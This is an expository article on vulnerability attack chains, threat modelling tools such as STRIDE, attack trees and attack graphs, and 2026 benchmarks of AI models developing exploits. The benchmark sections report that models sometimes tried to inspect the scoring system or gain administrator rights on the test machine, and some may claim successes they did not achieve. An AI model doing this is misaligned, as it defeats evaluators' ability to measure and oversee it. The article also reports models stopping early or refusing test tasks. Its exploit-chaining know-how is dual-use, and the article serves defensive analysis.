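# AI Models That Link Vulnerabilities into Attack Chains, and the Dual Use of Threat Modelling

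## Flaws, exploits, attack chains and threat models

An attack chain is a sequence of flaws or steps in which each makes the next possible, up to the attacker's goal. Intruders need chains because the makers of important software build defences in layers, so a mistake in one layer seldom opens the others. Threat modelling is the defender's version of this reasoning, in which the people who build or run a system work out what it must protect, who might attack it and by what routes, and what to do about it. Both activities are decades old, but in 2026 AI models began to build chains themselves, in simulated networks and against real software. This ability is dual-use because anyone who can trace a route into a system can either use it to attack or tell the owner which step to block.

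### From a flaw to a working exploit

Most mistakes in a program do not affect security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that could let someone break a security rule, such as the rule that a web page may not read files on a visitor's computer. NIST, the American standards institute, defines *vulnerability* more broadly in its glossary to include weak procedures and internal controls. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, whether or not the maker knows about it. Researchers who find one commonly practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay.

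A researcher usually starts by making a proof of concept, an input that shows the flaw is real without necessarily doing harm, such as a file that crashes a program. Many researchers stop there, according to *One day short of a full chain* (2021), by the security laboratory of the software-hosting company GitHub, and nobody expects such an input to break into a computer reliably. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that a proof of concept shows only that a flaw is reachable or reproducible, and that earlier tests of AI models mostly stopped at that stage.

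The next stage is the exploit primitive, a limited ability gained from a flaw that can be used to build an exploit. A typical one is the ability to read memory that a program should keep private, which gives the attacker information but no control. An exploit is a working method that uses a vulnerability to gain something the system should forbid, and it may require several primitives. ExploitBench, a test built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, divides this progression into 16 separately checked abilities in five tiers. At the top tier, the attacker can run any code inside the target program. Even then, the exploit may be too unreliable to use. Attackers sometimes get only one attempt, as Cheng and colleagues note, so reliability matters a great deal in exploits that people buy and sell. A report that a model found a hundred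 vulnerabilities therefore does not show how many of them anyone could use.

### Why one flaw seldom suffices

Layering defences is called defence in depth. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, describes an example in *The zero-days are numbered*: the browser runs each website in its own sandbox, an enclosure with few permissions, and attackers respond by combining a flaw in the code that draws web pages with a flaw in the sandbox.

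The chain that GitHub describes combined three flaws to give an attacker full control of an Android phone after its user visited a malicious web page. The first, in the Chrome browser's audio code, let the page run the attacker's code, but only inside the browser's sandbox. The second, in Chrome's payment code, let the attacker's code out of the sandbox with the permissions of an ordinary app. The third, in a graphics driver from the chip maker Qualcomm, raised those permissions to the level of the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls everything else on the device. The driver flaw alone would have been of no use to a remote attacker, who had no app on the phone to start from.

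A single researcher built the whole chain from public research, with no resources but time, working backwards from the kernel to the web page. GitHub uses the case to argue against assuming that a state is behind every sophisticated attack. The point is fair, but crucial parts of the chain existed only in the test version of Chrome, so the case is weak evidence of the resources needed to build a chain against a fully updated phone. The makers had fixed all three flaws before GitHub published.

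Besides barriers such as the sandbox, makers add mitigations, which are built-in defences that make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. Apple's September 2025 article *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes one in which the hardware attaches a secret tag to each block of memory and rejects any request that carries the wrong tag. The programming mistake is still in the code, but an attempt to exploit it now usually ends in a crash. Apple's own attack researchers took exploit chains from earlier real attacks and tried to rebuild them to work on protected devices. An attacker who loses one link can normally swap in a similar flaw, but the researchers could not restore any of the chains because the mitigation blocked steps that every substitute also needed.

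That was a maker's test of its own product. Tsai's *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* quotes researchers who have since used a chain of two flaws to get past the protection on a Mac, with help from an AI model. Mitigations mostly make attacks more expensive rather than impossible. Mozilla says it worked on that basis for years, aiming to make exploits so expensive that only actors with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those actors would hesitate to use them casually.

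### Two senses of "chain"

In the Android case, the chain is inside one device, and each flaw gets the attacker past one barrier to full control. Security writers also use "chain" for a route across many machines in a network. For example, an intruder might take over an office computer, search it for passwords and information about neighbouring machines, log on to a server with someone else's account, and continue until they reach the payroll database.

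Many steps in a network attack chain involve no software flaw. They often rely on permissions and careless settings instead. ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, includes the use of valid accounts. It also includes an everyday command that technicians use to check a network connection, because intruders run it to learn where they are (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018).

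The two kinds of chain require different abilities. Breaking out of a browser takes deep knowledge of one program, and a small error can ruin the attempt. Crossing a network takes persistence, keeping a good record of what has been learned, and choosing among many openings, most of which lead nowhere. Evaluators can test browser chains on single programs with known flaws, and network chains in a cyber range, a simulated network built for attack and defence exercises. Success at one kind is poor evidence of success at the other, although a chain within a single program can be the first step of a chain across a network.

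### Threat modelling and its tools

Threat modelling starts from a description of a system, so a team can begin before any code exists. Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025), in *Auspex*, a paper from the bank JP Morgan Chase, trace the practice to the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s. Its product is a threat model, which typically contains a description of the system, a list of threats and a countermeasure for each. Done by hand, the work takes weeks to months. (Threat modellers often call any countermeasure a "mitigation", a looser use of the word than the one above.)

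Adam Shostack, a consultant who earlier worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, reduced the practice to four questions. His *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) defends their exact wording. The first is "What are we working on?", which teams often answer with a data flow diagram, a drawing of how information moves between the parts of a system. He prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" invites a team to reopen every decision already set in code. The second, "What can go wrong?", is deliberately loose, so that people without training can answer and nobody argues over what counts as a threat. The third, "What are we going to do about it?", covers more than repair, since a team may also remove a feature, accept a risk or transfer it to someone else. The last is "Did we do a good job?", to which the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat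 modeling?* adds the word "enough". Shostack sees how the addition helps beginners but thinks it draws attention away from long-term quality, since nobody can easily say what "good enough" is.

In a footnote, he advises each team to model the part it is working on. He is wary of practitioners who fear missing "compositional threats", which appear only when one looks at the whole, and so keep widening their analysis until little of it leads to action. This is sensible advice for running a project, but an attack chain is a compositional threat. The people responsible for Chrome's audio code, its sandbox and the Qualcomm driver could each have had a sound threat model of their own part without any of those models containing the route that joined the three.

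STRIDE is a memory aid for the second question. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, proposed it to Microsoft's product teams, and the letters stand for six ways in which things go wrong:

- spoofing, or passing oneself off as another user;
- tampering with data;
- repudiation, where someone can deny an act because no trace of it exists;
- information disclosure;
- denial of service, or making a system unusable;
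- elevation of privilege, where a user gains powers that the system should withhold.

*Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes a later method, usable by non-experts, that checks each element of a data flow diagram against the STRIDE categories. This produces a list of threats with candidate countermeasures, since each category has its own usual remedies. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that the categories overlap, since an intruder who elevates privileges can then tamper with data. Kohnfelder and Garg had already noted that in sophisticated attacks "one minor break-in leads to another", but a list of threats does not record the order of the break-ins.

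Attack trees record how the steps of an attack depend on one another. In Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999), the attacker's goal is the root, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. Some branches are alternatives (OR). For example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, cutting the door, learning the combination, or arranging beforehand for a faulty installation. Other branches are joint requirements (AND). To overhear the combination, the thief must listen in and get the owner to say it. The analyst assigns a cost to each basic step, then calculates the costs of the steps above. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch, and an AND node takes the sum of its branches' costs.

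With Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack on the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cheapest attack still costs only $60,000, because threatening the person is now cheaper than bribing them. An analyst can therefore use the tree to rank attacks and estimate how much a countermeasure would raise the attacker's costs. The tree also shows why a system is only as strong as its weakest point when an attacker has alternatives, but blocking one step can defeat an attack that needs every step, as in the chains Apple tested. A tree omits any attack that nobody thought of. A related diagram, the attack graph, shows the states an attacker can reach and the flaws or permissions that lead from one to the next.

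Unlike both tools, ATT&CK records what real intruders have done. It sorts their behaviour into tactics (short-term goals, such as keeping access to a machine), techniques (the means to those goals) and procedures (the particular ways known groups have carried them out). The first public version, in May 2015, held 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The part that covers company networks now holds 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), and the October 2026 release added a campaign in which intruders used AI to help breach Mexican government systems. Defenders use the catalogue to see which behaviours their monitoring would miss. Strom and colleagues warn against treating it as a checklist, because many of the listed actions are also routine office work and no organisation can raise an alarm at all of them. They also say that red teams, which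 organisations ask to attack them as a test, can use the catalogue to plan operations that get around particular defences.

### Capability, uplift and harm

Arguments about AI and hacking often conflate three quantities. The first is capability, which is what a model can do alone with given tools and a given token budget (the amount of text it may read and write during one attempt). Evaluators measure it with exploit benchmarks, cyber ranges and capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security puzzles solved by retrieving a hidden string.

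Uplift is the improvement in a person's results with AI over what the same kind of person achieves without it, so measuring it requires a comparison group. If novices break into a practice machine in 10 per cent of attempts unaided and in 40 per cent with a model, the uplift is 30 percentage points. Professionals who already succeed 95 per cent of the time can gain at most 5 points from the same model on that task. A model's capability alone does not determine its uplift. A model that always fails at the last step may still save an expert weeks, while a beginner may gain little from a model that could finish alone if they cannot set it up. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and account checks meant to stop misuse of a deployed model. They reduce what a user can get out of the model but do not change its underlying capability.

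The harm to victims depends on much besides the AI model. A vulnerability does no damage by itself, as IEEE, the engineers' association, points out; somebody capable must want to use it and have a path to it. The standard American definition of risk, reproduced by ND-ISAC, a body for sharing security information, therefore combines the likelihood of an event with its impact. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act draws a similar line by requiring makers to report "actively exploited" vulnerabilities, which *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) treats as a separate class. Even very sophisticated attacks can harm few people. The only system-level attacks on iPhones that Apple reports seeing in real use come from commercial spyware, whose exploit chains cost millions of dollars and target a very small number of people. Such attacks may not remain this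 limited if AI makes the chains cheap.

This possibility is why the subject became pressing in 2026. Cheng and colleagues write that in February the strongest models could barely develop exploits in simulations with most defences switched off. By May they were reporting that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview joined primitives into complete chains against widely used software. Partly for that reason, Anthropic withheld the model from general release, and it expected others of the same level to be widely available within six to twelve months. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, confirmed that the model could also carry out multi-stage network attacks on its own, so the change applied to both kinds of chain. In April Mozilla had released fixes for the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities and concluded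 that defenders could at last win "decisively". Mozilla had worked with Anthropic on the project and has a team able to drop everything else for repairs, which many software makers lack. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders, provided they can make patches and get them to users quickly.

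## How separate flaws combine, and why the analysis serves both sides

An attack graph describes each step an intruder could take by its preconditions, which must be true before the step can work, and its results, which are true afterwards. Logging on to a file server, for example, requires a network connection to the server and a valid password, and results in access to the files. Two flaws combine when the result of one supplies a precondition of the other. A flaw that gives an intruder little on its own can therefore matter a great deal if it supplies the last missing precondition of another step.

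### Routes and cuts

Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002), in *Minimization and Reliability Analyses of Attack Graphs*, define an attack graph formally. A state describes the whole network at one moment: which services are running, which machines trust one another, and what powers the intruder has on each machine. A step leads from a state where its preconditions hold to a state where its results hold. An attack is any path from a starting state to one where the intruder has reached the goal. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002) compares the attack graph with an attack tree, in which every chain has its own branch. The graph merges states that several chains share, but it can still easily grow far too large.

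A computer finds the routes by starting with what the intruder has, applying every step whose preconditions hold, and repeating this from each new state until no new states appear. It then discards the states that do not lead to the goal. The program that Jha and colleagues used works backwards from the goal, so it does not explore irrelevant flaws. Their test network had two machines behind a firewall, one of them running a database, and they modelled four kinds of attack step. When they added two machines, four more kinds of step, several vulnerabilities and flexible firewall settings, the graph grew to 5,948 states and 68,364 connections.

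Defenders search the same graph for a cut, a set of steps whose removal leaves no path to the goal. They can easily check a proposed set of repairs by deleting the steps it prevents and seeing whether any path remains. Finding the smallest cut is much harder. Jha and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their approximation repeatedly removes the step that occurs in the most remaining attacks, until no attacks are left. The resulting cut may be larger than necessary, but they can prove a limit on how much larger.

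Their test network also shows that a flaw's individual severity can be misleading. One of the four steps immediately gave an outsider complete control of a machine, so it would probably come first on most repair lists. Yet an intruder could still take over the database machine without that step, though no longer without raising an alarm. The other three steps were all necessary, so preventing any one of them protected the database machine.

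### A clinic with five weaknesses

Suppose an intruder wants a small clinic's patient records. (The clinic and its numbers are fictional.) The intruder can reach a staff account in two ways. One is to exploit two weaknesses in sequence, which works 90% of the time for the first and 50% for the second. The other is to use a login the clinic gave a supplier, which works 20% of the time. From the staff account, the intruder still needs an over-broad permission that lets staff into the backup storage (80%) and an unencrypted backup (90%).

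If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chances along a sequence multiply, so the first way to the account works with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Both ways fail with probability 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, so the intruder reaches the account with probability 0.56. The last two steps succeed together with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The overall risk is 0.56 × 0.72, or about 40%.

| Weakness | Chance that it works for the intruder | Risk left after repairing it alone |
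|---|---|---|
| First weakness before the staff account | 90% | 14% |
| Second weakness before the staff account | 50% | 14% |
| Supplier's login | 20% | 32% |
| Over-broad permission | 80% | None |
| Unencrypted backup | 90% | None |

A clinic that scored each flaw separately by how easy it is to exploit might repair the first weakness first and still face a 14% risk. Repairing the permission would remove the risk, despite its lower score, because every route passes through it. The scores also make the first weakness look much more urgent than the second, although repairing either one closes the same chain and leaves the same risk.

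However, "none" means none of the routes in the graph. Suppose the clinic has forgotten a copy of the records on a test machine, which an intruder with a staff account can open 30% of the time. Repairing the permission, which had looked like a complete fix, now leaves a risk of 17%, while repairing the 50% weakness leaves 16%. This is a good reason to keep several layers of defence even when one looks sufficient on the graph.

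The 40% figure also depends on the intruder being able to fail at one way and try the other unnoticed. If the first failure gets the intruder shut out, the intruder's best choice is the 45% way, and the risk is 32%. Jha and colleagues account for detection like this, assuming that the intruder always picks the option with the best odds. With made-up probabilities, their intruder takes over the database machine unnoticed 20% of the time. A sensor on the connection between the two machines cuts this to 2.5%, while one on the database machine cuts it only to 16%. Neither sensor fixes a flaw, so a list of flaws would give no reason to choose one over the other.

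### What the early tools needed

Red teams originally drew attack graphs by hand, sometimes on floor-to-ceiling whiteboards. In *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and colleagues (2002) call drawing by hand tedious, error-prone and impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. They automated it with model checking, which searches the possible behaviour of a formal model for violations of a stated rule, but somebody still had to write the model. A method from Sandia National Laboratories similarly needed "attack templates" and a file describing the computer system to match them to.

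*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) reduced the manual work by drawing on public databases of flaws. The tool scans each machine and records its flaws and settings as facts, and a logic engine applies general rules to those facts. Under one rule, an attacker who can reach a program over the network can run code with the program's permissions if the program has a certain kind of flaw. Because the rules cover kinds of flaw, a newly reported flaw rarely needs a new rule.

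The engine is fast because it is built on the assumption that an intruder who gains one power never loses another. It can therefore derive each fact once and ignore the order of the steps. It analysed an artificial network of 2,000 machines in about 16 seconds. The assumption is a simplification, because one step in the test network that Jha and colleagues used shuts down the service it exploits.

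On a real network with seven hundred users, MulVAL's scanner found four flaws on the workstations, but only one let an outsider in. The other three required an account on the machine, and the administrators trusted everyone who had one. They patched the one flaw and could leave the other three, which would have required restarting the machines to fix. This was sensible only as long as no outsider could steal a trusted account, as the clinic's intruder does.

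MulVAL still needed 393 lines of hand-written rules and a machine-readable description of each flaw's effects. Administrators also had to enter who held which account and where the data was. It could handle 84% of the reported flaws in one version of Linux. It could not analyse flaws that only leak or alter information, because the vulnerability database did not record precisely what an attacker could read or change.

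Other researchers, including David Brumley, later a co-author of ExploitBench, automated the step from a flaw to an exploit within a single program. In *AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011), they wrote two conditions as a logical formula: the input must trigger a flaw, and it must give the attacker control. Their system then searched for an input that met both. It produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source projects, including two for previously unknown flaws. The system needed the source code, an exact formal definition of success and some manual preparation, and the researchers did not try to defeat common mitigations.

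*Automatic Exploit Generation*, a later overview of this research at Carnegie Mellon, presents the technique as a defensive tool, because developers have far more known bugs than they can repair at once and a working exploit proves that a bug deserves priority. The overview also openly discusses offensive use, but describes the field as far from producing "weapons-grade exploits" for arbitrary programs. In *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, Heelan writes that his solver-based method of 2009 worked in some settings with few protections but was not a reasonable way to exploit real-world software.

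Language models can read a security advisory, a configuration file or source code as people wrote it, without anyone translating the problem first, and they can suggest a step for which nobody has written a rule. However, they may overlook a route or propose one that does not exist, whereas the graph that Jha and colleagues construct provably contains every attack that their formal model allows and no irrelevant states.

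Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, tried to combine the two approaches. Language models helped draft MulVAL's rules, ordinary scanners supplied the facts, and MulVAL's logic engine derived the routes. On 54 capture-the-flag tasks involving websites, the system always produced a graph that reached the goal, typically in 25 seconds. But on average the graphs contained only 54% of the kinds of vulnerability that a task required, and 84% of the routes were unrelated to them. A defender could not safely compute a cut from such a graph. The researchers attribute the gaps to missing facts as well as missing rules. They drafted the rules with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken, and still had to inspect the drafted rules by hand.

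### Why reliability matters in long chains

An attacker's chance of completing a chain falls with each added step, because the probabilities of success multiply. Evaluators test AI models on one simulated company attack that has 32 steps. An attacker with 95% reliability per step would complete a chain of that length in 19% of attempts (0.95 to the power of 32). At 99% reliability, the figure is 72%. An improvement that would barely show up in a test of single steps can therefore make an attacker succeed in most attempts at a chain that used to fail most of the time.

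Retrying helps even more. If the attacker notices each failure and can repeat the step once with the same odds, a step with a 95% chance of success fails only when both attempts do, with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The whole chain then succeeds 92% of the time. A model that retries failed steps can therefore complete the chain more often than a more accurate model that doesn't.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that similar arithmetic roughly fitted data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. The data covered 170 tasks, some in cybersecurity. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time completes two-hour tasks a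 quarter of the time. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

Ord's model fit METR's data only approximately. It predicts that the tasks AI models complete 80% of the time are about three times shorter than those they complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the source of the data, reports that they are four to six times shorter. In February 2026 Ord changed his view and concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on.

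Zhao (2026) replies in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish this. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve, because easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes as length increases. Mixtures also change the arithmetic for the 32-step chain. Suppose the success rate per step averages 95% but is 99% on half of the networks and 91% on the other half. The chain then succeeds in 39% of attempts overall, twice as often as it would if the rate were 95% on every network.

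Retries are also less independent than the calculation assumes. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, the expected figure would be about 60%. A model that fails once has often met something it cannot do. If a retry after a failure works only half the time, the 32-step chain's chance of success falls from 92% to 44%.

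It is still unclear whether the risk of failing rises or falls during a task. Zhao's own test suggests that it rises for five of the strongest models in METR's first data release, but the test depends on assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the second release, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

Steps in an attack can also succeed or fail together for other reasons. A stolen password may open several machines, and one alarm may end the whole attempt. A single mitigation can also block many substitutes, as in Apple's tests. When steps in a sequence tend to succeed together, multiplying their separate chances of success understates the risk. If every intruder who can exploit the clinic's second weakness can also exploit the first, that route into the staff account works 50% of the time, rather than the 45% that multiplication gives. When alternative routes tend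 to fail together, multiplying their separate chances of failure overstates the risk.

For these reasons, the clinic's 40% is better for comparing repairs than for predicting a break-in. The conclusion about cuts is more reliable because, if every route needs the permission, removing it blocks them all, regardless of the probabilities or how they depend on one another.

### How far the capability is symmetrical

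Attackers and defenders can use the same reasoning to build attack chains, since the program that finds an intruder's routes also finds the steps the owner should block. But an attacker needs only one route that works, so an incomplete graph can be enough, while a defender has to know that no route avoids the repairs. A record of one successful attack is therefore enough for the attacker, but it doesn't show the defender what other routes exist. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), which compares attack graphs from language models with those of human experts, makes the related point that a graph should represent an exercise conceptually, not copy every step along a single path.

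A defender can cut every attack route without repairing every flaw. The clinic has five weaknesses but needs only one repair, provided that its graph is complete. Security people often say that the attacker has to succeed only once while the defender has to succeed every time, but this exaggerates the defender's difficulty.

Defenders also have better information. MulVAL starts from the firewall settings, the account list and the file-sharing arrangements, which an outsider would have to discover piece by piece at the risk of setting off an alarm. An owner can test openly, on a copy if necessary, and a failed attempt does little harm. If a model finds a certain route in only one run out of five, twenty independent runs have a 99% chance of finding it at least once. Real runs are not fully independent, so the owner may do better to use several models or give them different starting points.

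The owner can also change the system itself. In one simulated attack that Ou and colleagues describe, the intruder uses a flaw in a web server to reach a file server, exploits a second flaw there, and then tampers with programs that the workstations run. They suggest moving the web pages onto the web server and blocking traffic from the outer part of the network to the inner part, which removes the route without patching either flaw.

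Defenders can prepare for flaws that nobody has found. MulVAL lets an administrator suppose that a program has an undiscovered flaw and see whether it would open a route to protected data. For a network of 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software, it can test one such flaw in each program in 12 seconds, and every pair in 273 seconds. If a single new flaw would expose the data, the administrator can add a barrier before anyone finds one. An intruder gains much less from the same exercise, because breaking in requires a real flaw.

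Many defenders cannot fully use these advantages. Owners forget supplier logins and old copies of data, so they often know the design less well than they should. They may be unable to restart a machine that patients or customers depend on. A clinic cannot rewrite its supplier's software, though it can narrow a permission or encrypt a backup.

Patches can also help attackers. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues compared vulnerable programs with their patched versions and automatically generated exploits for five Microsoft programs. A patch can thus show attackers what was wrong before all users have installed it. This makes Schneier's condition that defenders must get patches to users quickly hard to meet, and AI models that shorten the attacker's work make it harder.

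Attackers who do not care which company they hit have another advantage. A 32-step chain that succeeds against a single company 19% of the time will succeed against at least one of ten similar companies 88% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Each company still has to find and block the attack routes into its own systems. Mozilla, which has its own code and a team to repair it, is much better placed to benefit from the analysis than a clinic with no security staff.

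## Benchmarks of turning a known flaw into an exploit

Until 2026, most tests of whether AI models could attack real software checked only whether they could make it crash. In CyberGym, a set of 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects, a model succeeds if it writes an input that crashes the flawed program. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) puts the best score in the original CyberGym study at 20%. By June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 81.8% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had reached 83.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Scores were now so high and close together that the test could hardly rank the strongest models. A high score was also weak evidence of danger, because a fuzzer, which feeds a program random inputs until something breaks, can also trigger a flaw but cannot exploit it.

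Cheng and colleagues explain that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic first reported on it, so Anthropic had the model find and exploit new flaws instead. Two academic benchmarks followed in May. ExploitBench tracks how far a model gets toward exploiting each of 41 flaws in one browser engine, and ExploitGym counts complete exploits across 898 flaws in many programs. Both use only flaws that the software's developers have already patched, which limits the harm of publishing the tasks.

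### Scoring without a human

A successful exploit is harder to verify than a crash, which the computer reports, because a model may claim a success it has not achieved. In both benchmarks, the evaluators therefore generate a secret random value for each run and put it where only a working exploit could access or use it. They also run the finished exploit against a clean copy of the target, because the model may have altered the copy it worked on.

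ExploitBench runs each submission three times with the memory rearranged, and credits an ability only if the submission demonstrates it every time. This rule denies credit to exploits that work only sometimes, and to those that rely on a memory address the model learned during practice and wrote into the exploit. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with such addresses, and none earned credit. In 19 other cases, a model tried to inspect the scoring system or to gain administrator rights on the test machine.

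A secret can prove that an exploit works, but it doesn't show which flaw the exploit used. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds AI agents as judges, which read the full record of an attempt and decide whether the model exploited the assigned flaw. To test the judges, two researchers labelled 58 attempts by hand. GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 56. Both of Claude's errors gave credit for exploiting an unrelated flaw. For most models, Wang and colleagues used both judges and settled disagreements by hand, but only Claude judged the runs that Anthropic carried out, so Mythos Preview's score may be slightly too high. Lee and Brumley reject AI judges as inconsistent, but their own scoring has a weakness that a later model exposed.

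### How far models get in ExploitBench

The 41 flaws are in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and Edge. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw, the patch and debugging tools, but no proof of concept. An attacker is in much the same position on the day a patch comes out.

V8's usual mitigations stay on, including its own sandbox, which keeps a page's data in one region of memory. An attacker who reaches the top tier controls the whole V8 process, which in a browser is like controlling one tab. The browser's outer sandbox would still contain the attacker, so even a perfect result corresponds only to the first link of the Android chain that GitHub described.

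Each attempt lasts up to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than time or money because AI companies differ widely in speed and price. The table covers five of the nine models and shows on how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts.

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
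|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 5 |
| Gained a primitive inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Gained a primitive outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Could run any code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pass-or-fail test would have produced only the last row, where every model except Mythos Preview scores zero. Haiku 4.5 rarely triggered a flaw, while GPT-5.5 demonstrated every ability but the last on one flaw, yet both would have received the same score. GPT-5.5 completed that exploit when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Someone who saw only passes and fails might have thought the model had suddenly gained a new ability, when it had already been one step away.

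Most of the stronger public models could gain a primitive inside V8's sandbox, but they almost never escaped it. Mythos Preview escaped on 21 flaws and gained full control on 18 of those. The public models' results also depended heavily on the type of flaw. They did best on flaws in WebAssembly, a compact format for web programs, and gained no primitives from flaws in the part of V8 that compiles a page's code as it runs. Mythos Preview exploited both types.

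Lee and Brumley think the other models would not have succeeded with more turns, because the failed attempts did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. They also argue that each further ability takes about ten times as many turns as the one before, but their figures do not fit this. In its successful runs, Mythos Preview typically had its first primitives within about 40 turns and the complete exploit after 110 to 200.

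Averaging the partial results loses much of the detail in the ladder. AppSec Adventures' *ExploitBench* (2026) reports the public leaderboard of 18 May, on which Mythos Preview demonstrated an average of 9.9 of the 16 abilities and GPT-5.5 demonstrated 5.5. GPT-5.5's average was more than half of Mythos Preview's, but it produced less than a tenth as many complete exploits (2 against 21).

Cheng and colleagues also give a figure of 21, which combines two versions of the test and so allows six attempts per flaw. Mythos Preview reached the top level on 18 flaws without coaching and on 16 with it. The coaching consisted of automatic reminders to submit unfinished work, to wrap up near the limit, or to carry on after stopping early. With coaching, GPT-5.5 gained primitives inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, and technical failures that cut its attempts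 short roughly tripled. The scores therefore depend on the software that runs the model as well as on the model itself.

On the 18 flaws that Mythos Preview exploited without coaching, it typically succeeded in two out of three attempts. An attempt cost $204 on average. Google pays $10,000 to the first person to submit a working exploit for one of these flaws, but the exploit must also work on Google's own test servers. Public exploits for one flaw depended partly on luck, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the same plan with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. This is good evidence that the model was not simply copying published exploits, though Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

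### ExploitGym and its unintended wins

ExploitGym's tasks include 520 flaws in ordinary programs and libraries (such as the video software FFmpeg), 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and a proof of concept, but not the patch. A developer with a new crash report starts from a similar position, as does an attacker who has just found a crash. The model has one two-hour attempt to run code with unauthorized privileges and retrieve a hidden flag. In the main test, the standard mitigations were off.

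Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws (17%), GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%) and GPT-5.4 exploited 54. No other model exploited more than 15. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on ordinary programs and on V8, but GPT-5.5 produced more exploits (22 against 12) for the Linux kernel, which Wang and colleagues consider the hardest target. Only 91 flaws were exploited by both of these models, so an attacker with access to both could have exploited 186.

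These totals leave out break-ins that used a flaw other than the assigned one. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 69 of them this way, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, 90 of them this way. Usually the model had found a more useful flaw nearby, but occasionally it concluded that the assigned flaw was unexploitable and searched the program for others.

Wang and colleagues leave these wins out of the main score because they want to compare models on the same flaws, and because a developer needs to know how serious a particular flaw is. An attacker would not care which flaw worked, so the flag count is probably a better measure of the threat from attackers. However, a model may sometimes have remembered a flaw in an old version of a program rather than discovered it.

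The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 shrinks from 37 tasks to 16 when counted by flags. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The flag count gives this argument some support, but the ExploitBench results do not.

The 17% success rate is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable. Models exploited 239 different flaws across all the runs, including some longer ones, so at least that many are exploitable. Some failures also reflect a lack of effort rather than ability. Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early after judging a flaw unexploitable, and it exploited 7 flaws, while its predecessor Opus 4.6 exploited 15. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds.

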